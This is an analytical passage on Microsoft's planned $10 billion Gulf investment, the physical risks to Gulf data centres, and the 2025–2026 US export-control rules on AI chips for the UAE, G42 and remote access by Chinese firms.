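On 23 September, Smith told Reuters that Microsoft would invest over $10 billion in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030, and would also spend over $400 million on undersea and overland cables across the Middle East. In Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, he says Microsoft is "sustaining all the investments we planned to make before this conflict started" and adding to them. He declined to break down the total by country or project, partly for security reasons.

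It is hard to tell how much of the $10 billion is new. Microsoft had already promised to spend $7.9 billion in the UAE from 2026 to 2029, and 钛媒体's *微软计划2030年前向中东投资超100亿美元，加强AI基础设施建设*, a brief from a Chinese technology news site, states that the $10 billion includes that sum. Reuters does not make clear whether it does. The overlap is plausible because TradeArabia's *Microsoft commits over $10bn to Middle East AI, cloud expansion* (2026) describes the new total as capital and operating spending, which the $7.9 billion also covers.

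The table shows three ways the two sums could fit together, in billions of dollars. The second row assumes that Microsoft spends the $7.9 billion evenly over four years, and so had spent about $1.4 billion by the time of the pledge.

| What the $10 billion includes | Earlier UAE commitment within it | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| All of the $7.9 billion | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| Only the part not yet spent | about 6.5 | about 3.5 |
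| None of it | 0 | 10.0 |

"Everything else" covers Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, plus any further spending in the UAE, including all of its spending there in 2030. If Microsoft kept up its UAE spending that year, that would take about $2 billion. This would leave almost nothing for the other three countries in the first row, and about $1.5 billion in the second. Microsoft said "more than" $10 billion, so the amounts left could be somewhat higher, but if the sums overlap, the commitment adds fairly little to its earlier plans.

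The pledge alone therefore does not confirm that the UAE will receive its full $7.9 billion. Microsoft could reach $10 billion while moving some of the UAE's share to neighbouring countries, and outsiders would not notice without a breakdown. Smith's statement that all the earlier plans stood is better evidence, though it is only a promise. In December, Dina still described the $7.9 billion as Microsoft's plan, and Kamel said it included the Khazna expansion. Microsoft has not publicly reduced the commitment, but there is no published account of what it has spent since the war began.

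Warner (2026), in *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*, calls the September plan a vote of confidence in the region but notes that it is tiny compared with global spending on AI. Both points seem fair. A company that expected to leave would be unlikely to pay for new cables, but Microsoft can also afford to risk $10 billion over more than four years.

### The argument over building in the Gulf

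Critics of building data centres in the Gulf argue that they are easy to disable. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, points out that a drone can do this without reaching the computers. Chips overheat quickly without cooling, so destroying some of the chillers, which usually stand outside or on the roof, can shut down a whole facility. Fences and guards cannot stop such an attack. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, suggested that companies set on expanding in the Middle East might need missile defence for their data centres.

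Such protection would cost money, and so would insurance. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, told Anadolu that until recently nobody had seriously modelled the risk of air attacks on data centres, and that insurers and company boards now had to. Winter-Levy expects this reassessment to make it more expensive for the Gulf to attract business. Undersea cables are also vulnerable. Kahn reports that 17 of them run through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. In March, both that route and the Strait of Hormuz were in conflict zones. Microsoft's $400 million for additional connections could help with this, but it would not protect the buildings.

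Military use of commercial clouds makes the danger harder to manage. The laws of war protect a data centre that serves civilians, but one that also does military work can become a lawful target if the expected military gain outweighs the civilian harm. Cloud companies do not publish where each customer's work runs, and they can move it between sites. As RUSI explains, an attacker therefore cannot reliably tell which buildings matter to its enemy. A bank in Dubai may share a building with a customer that Iran wants to hit, and it has no good way to find out.

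The region still has what attracted the companies: cheap energy, plenty of state money and a position between Europe and Asia. The threat to the UAE has eased. Reuters reported in September that Iran had largely spared the country since May, although several of its neighbours still faced threats. The Emirati government is looking at ways to protect future sites, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the government is considering putting some underground. Amazon, which suffered the damage, says it remains committed to its customers in the UAE and Bahrain.

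Winter-Levy also expects attacks on data centres to spread beyond the Middle East as AI becomes more important. If so, avoiding the Gulf would reduce the risk but not remove it. Unlike most other places with large data centres, however, the Gulf is within range of a government that has already carried out such attacks and published lists of further targets.

How much the risk from Iran should matter depends on what a data centre is for. Developers can train a large model almost anywhere with enough power and chips, so there is a good case for doing it out of Iran's range. Emirati banks and ministries need nearby services that comply with local law, and Microsoft cannot provide all of those from Europe. Its existing UAE business is therefore easier to justify than a 5-gigawatt campus, provided customers can keep backups abroad. Backing up the most sensitive data abroad may require the UAE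 to relax its rules or agree special protections with another country.

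## The dispute over chips for the Gulf and the end of licences, November 2025 to December 2026

On 19 November 2025, sixteen days after Smith's blog post, the US Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 itself and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Under the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if it meets "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish these requirements. BIS was still discussing them with the companies, so some may have been unsettled when the department announced the approvals.

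G42's allowance of 35,000 chips was about five to seven times as large as Microsoft's September licences, which probably covered 5,000 to 7,500 GPUs. If the department was counting Nvidia's combined units, each with two GPUs, the ratio was twice as high. But 35,000 is only about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that G42 would receive directly under the May 2025 framework.

Ownership of the chips matters because the owner decides who uses them. Microsoft runs its UAE chips as part of its own cloud and can cut off a customer. It is also an American company, so the US government can demand its records, fine it or prosecute its staff. The government has less power over G42. It can refuse G42 more chips or put it on the Entity List, but chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working for years. The assurance agreement between the two companies may not help much, because its rule on identifying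 users covers Microsoft's technology and presumably not chips that G42 buys from Nvidia and runs itself.

### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, BIS exempted G42, Microsoft and several others from needing licences. The final rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), also removed the UAE from two groups of countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missile technology. It added the UAE to Country Group A:5, whose members have the best access to licence exceptions. These exceptions let exporters ship controlled goods without applying for a licence if they meet set terms.

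BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's help in the Iran war, its trade with the United States and its investments there, which BIS valued at over $1 trillion. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Freifeld (2026) also points to the revenue that US technology companies stood to gain.

When the UAE moved to A:5, BIS kept its chip licence requirement for the country but exempted particular recipients. BIS had been enforcing the requirement only for certain country groups, including the one the UAE was leaving, so without a special provision the move would have freed every buyer in the UAE from it. Squire Patton Boggs, in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, therefore objects to press reports that made the rule sound like a general release. The table shows who gained what. "Other controlled goods" means those covered by Strategic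 Trade Authorization, a licence exception for military items, satellites and some civilian technology.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Other controlled goods | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Eligible | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Eligible | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence | Not eligible | 6 April 2027 |
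| MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed AI investor | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not eligible | – |
| Other companies | Licence needed unless BIS adds them to the list | Not eligible unless BIS adds them | – |

The final recipient and every end user must be on the list, so an exporter cannot send chips to G42 without a licence if an unlisted company will use them. The government's exemption does not cover state-owned corporations or contractors. *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, a client note from the law firm Steptoe, warns exporters to check that a shipment is licence-free. Khazna, which is to provide the buildings for Microsoft's 200-megawatt expansion, is not named on the list. That should not matter if Microsoft receives and operates the chips and Khazna is only the landlord, but BIS's rule does not address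 such arrangements.

G42 and Core42 must apply to BIS to stay on the list beyond their expiry date if they have not become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. BIS did not explain whether becoming a U.S. company means moving their headquarters, registering in the United States or selling a majority to American owners, any of which would be a large step for G42.

Companies that want to join the list apply to BIS. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which can review ordinary licence applications, have no stated role.

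BIS set no limit on the number of chips for listed recipients, although it described the rule as consistent with the May 2025 framework. It also set no security standard for the data centres and required no outside audits or regular reports on their customers. Ordinary record-keeping duties still apply, as do the restrictions on dangerous uses and blacklisted users in part 744 of the export regulations. BIS also has export control staff in the UAE who work with the local authorities.

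BIS expected to receive only about 50 fewer licence applications a year, but a single application can cover thousands of chips, and each one had given BIS a chance to impose conditions.

### Which safeguards still bind Microsoft

Microsoft's 2024 and 2025 licences came with security conditions. BIS did not mention earlier licences in the July rule, and neither BIS nor Microsoft appears to have said publicly what happened to the licences' conditions.

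Any chips that Microsoft has imported without a licence since 10 July carry no licence conditions. The conditions on chips it imported earlier under licence may still apply, or they may have lapsed because the same chips would no longer need a licence. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the licences. Even if the old conditions still apply, they will cover a smaller share of Microsoft's chips as it adds new ones.

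The assurance agreement still binds Microsoft and G42 because it is a contract between them and does not depend on the licences, but it is a weaker safeguard than the licences were. G42 promised to comply with US export controls as they evolve, so its obligations on exports shrink when Washington relaxes the rules. The agreement's security standards and its ban on Chinese firms training models with Microsoft's technology should be unaffected. Microsoft had to answer to the US government if it broke a licence condition. It is much less clear who would act if Microsoft neglected the agreement, because G42 has little reason to complain about lax supervision.

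### Diversion to China

Most of the criticism since November 2025 concerns Gulf deals in general, and some of it hardly applies to Microsoft. The concern about China applies to both Microsoft and G42, but more strongly to G42. The *Financial Times* report on G42's transfer of technology to Huawei gave G42's critics in Congress and the administration more reason for concern.

That transfer took place by 2022, before G42 promised to drop its Chinese suppliers and before the assurance agreement. It therefore bears on whether G42 can be trusted, but not on whether the present safeguards work. There seem to be no public reports that chips in Microsoft's UAE data centres have reached China, or that Chinese companies have used them in breach of the rules. G42 has told its critics that it chose the American side and removed its Chinese equipment.

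David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, argued in June 2025 that smuggling was easy to detect because the chips sit in server racks that weigh about two tons, and an inspector could visit the data centre and count them. Counting is a good way to check that racks have not disappeared from Abu Dhabi, but it does not show whether a Chinese customer is renting the chips remotely.

US law on the remote use of chips was weak when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lifted the licence requirement. Wiley (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces the gap to a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, in which BIS concluded that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS said that chips for companies with headquarters in embargoed countries needed a licence wherever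 those companies were (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). That clearly covered a Chinese company buying servers for its own use in Dubai, but it was less clear how far it covered one renting time on another company's servers. So for four months after the July rule, G42 could import chips without a licence while the limits on renting them out to Chinese companies remained uncertain.

Supporters of the sales reply that a refusal would push the Gulf towards Chinese suppliers. The Commerce Department presented the November 2025 approvals as a way to promote American leadership in AI. But China may not have had enough chips to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and that he expected most or all of them to stay in China. The UAE alone could receive up to 500,000 a year under its framework. Huawei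 has presumably increased its output since, so the argument may be stronger now, but in 2025 the UAE had no Chinese alternative on the scale it wanted.

### The stake in World Liberty Financial

In early 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an investment company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. The parties signed the deal four days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Four months later his administration agreed on the framework that would send chips to G42, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs.

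Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has been the most prominent critic of these ties. After the July rule she called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the decision and its security risks. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story, describes a second connection. MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with World Liberty's USD1, a stablecoin, or digital token meant to keep the value of one dollar. A stablecoin's issuer holds dollars or similar assets to back it and can keep the interest, so a payment of this size is valuable to the issuer.

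World Liberty denied that the investment had anything to do with chip policy, and no public document shows that it did. BIS gave military and commercial reasons for the July rule, which also gave eight American companies better terms than it gave G42. Those reasons do not explain why BIS promised to look favourably on applications involving one company, MGX. It made that promise in a single sentence and did not explain it. The president's family had a financial interest in good relations with the man who benefited, which is a serious conflict of interest whether or not it changed the outcome.

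Microsoft had no reported part in these transactions, and it obtained its first UAE licences from the Biden administration, before Sheikh Tahnoon's company bought the stake. Warren therefore objects more to the Trump administration and its Gulf deals than to Microsoft's investment. But Smith sits on G42's board with Sheikh Tahnoon, and a later Congress or president could reopen decisions that have also benefited Microsoft.

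### Computing power leaving the United States

Another worry is that the Gulf will attract data centres that companies would otherwise have built in the United States. The Biden administration tried to prevent this with the diffusion rule of January 2025. An American cloud company seeking the rule's broadest authorisation would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country, such as the UAE. The July 2026 rule has no such limits.

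Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, consider it unclear what the United States received in return for relaxing its controls. BIS said the rule would not compromise the construction of American digital infrastructure. But it did not tie the exemptions to matching Emirati investments, although the administration had done so with the 2025 approvals, so it is hard to tell what would happen to the exemptions if the money did not arrive.

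This objection is weak against Microsoft's investment so far, because the company's licensed chips were few by industry standards and much of the demand is local. A 5-gigawatt campus meant partly for American AI developers is more open to it. Political trouble in the United States could make such projects more attractive. Essaid (2026) suggests in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the Gulf* that uncertainty over US policy and turmoil at Nvidia could give the region's technology companies an advantage.

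### Surveillance and human rights

This concern is about the UAE's own government and applies even if China never gains access to the chips. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that US officials believed the Emirati government was using ToTok, a popular messaging app, to spy on its users. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates spyware, traced the app to companies connected with G42. ToTok's makers denied spying on users.

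Microsoft is directly exposed to this criticism because it supplies cloud and AI services to the Emirati authorities, including the system that runs Abu Dhabi's government services. Its main reply is that G42 has adopted Microsoft's policies on responsible AI. Microsoft can also withdraw services from a government, as it did in September 2025 when it cut off an Israeli military unit over the mass surveillance of Palestinians. But it acted only after a *Guardian* investigation, which suggests that a cloud provider may not notice such use on its own. Journalists would find such use harder to investigate in the UAE, where the government tightly restricts the press.

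The chip licences probably never gave much protection against surveillance. The conditions that Axios reported in 2024 dealt with China and other embargoed countries, and did not limit what Emirati agencies could do with Microsoft's computers. The July rule did, however, loosen a control connected with human rights by making UAE government agencies eligible to receive some "crime control" goods without a licence, subject to other restrictions. The United States controls this category, which includes police equipment, partly to discourage abuses abroad.

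### The rule on remote access, November 2026

On 16 November 2026, BIS filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule meant to close the rental gap. Such a rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before.

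The July rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The UAE is not among them, though the Commerce Secretary can add countries. American companies are exempt in the five countries if monthly reports are filed. Shipments to Microsoft in Malaysia will therefore involve more reporting under the rule than shipments to Microsoft in Abu Dhabi, which need no monthly reports.

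A separate control does apply in the UAE, because it covers data centres everywhere. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

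Being on the July list does not exempt Microsoft or G42 from the new control, which is in part 744 of the export regulations. BIS said in July that listed companies must still obey that part.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). At an estimated 60,000 for each GB300 GPU, the limit is about:

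12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GPUs

That is fewer than three racks, and about 3% of the computing power that Microsoft's licences had allowed it to accumulate in the UAE by September 2025.

An operator in the UAE now has several things to check:

- **Who the customer is.** The operator must carry out "robust due diligence", which includes direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in Macau or an embargoed country. A customer registered in Dubai may have a parent in Shenzhen.
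- **Who uses the computing power.** The rule covers indirect access, so the operator also has to look behind resellers and other intermediaries.
- **How much they use.** Data centres that share work and copy data as one system count together. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest.
- **What changes later.** If a data centre begins to serve such customers above the threshold after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original export.

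Operators cannot avoid the rule by not asking questions, since US export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. But a Chinese company could still rent fewer than 200 GPUs from each of several unconnected providers. Those GPUs would be of limited use for training a large model, which needs many chips with fast connections between them, but they could be enough to run trained models. The rule also does not cover an Emirati company that has no Chinese parent but does work that benefits China. The assurance agreement for Microsoft's technology is stricter on training, which it bars Chinese firms from doing at any scale.

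The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain the licence they need to continue.
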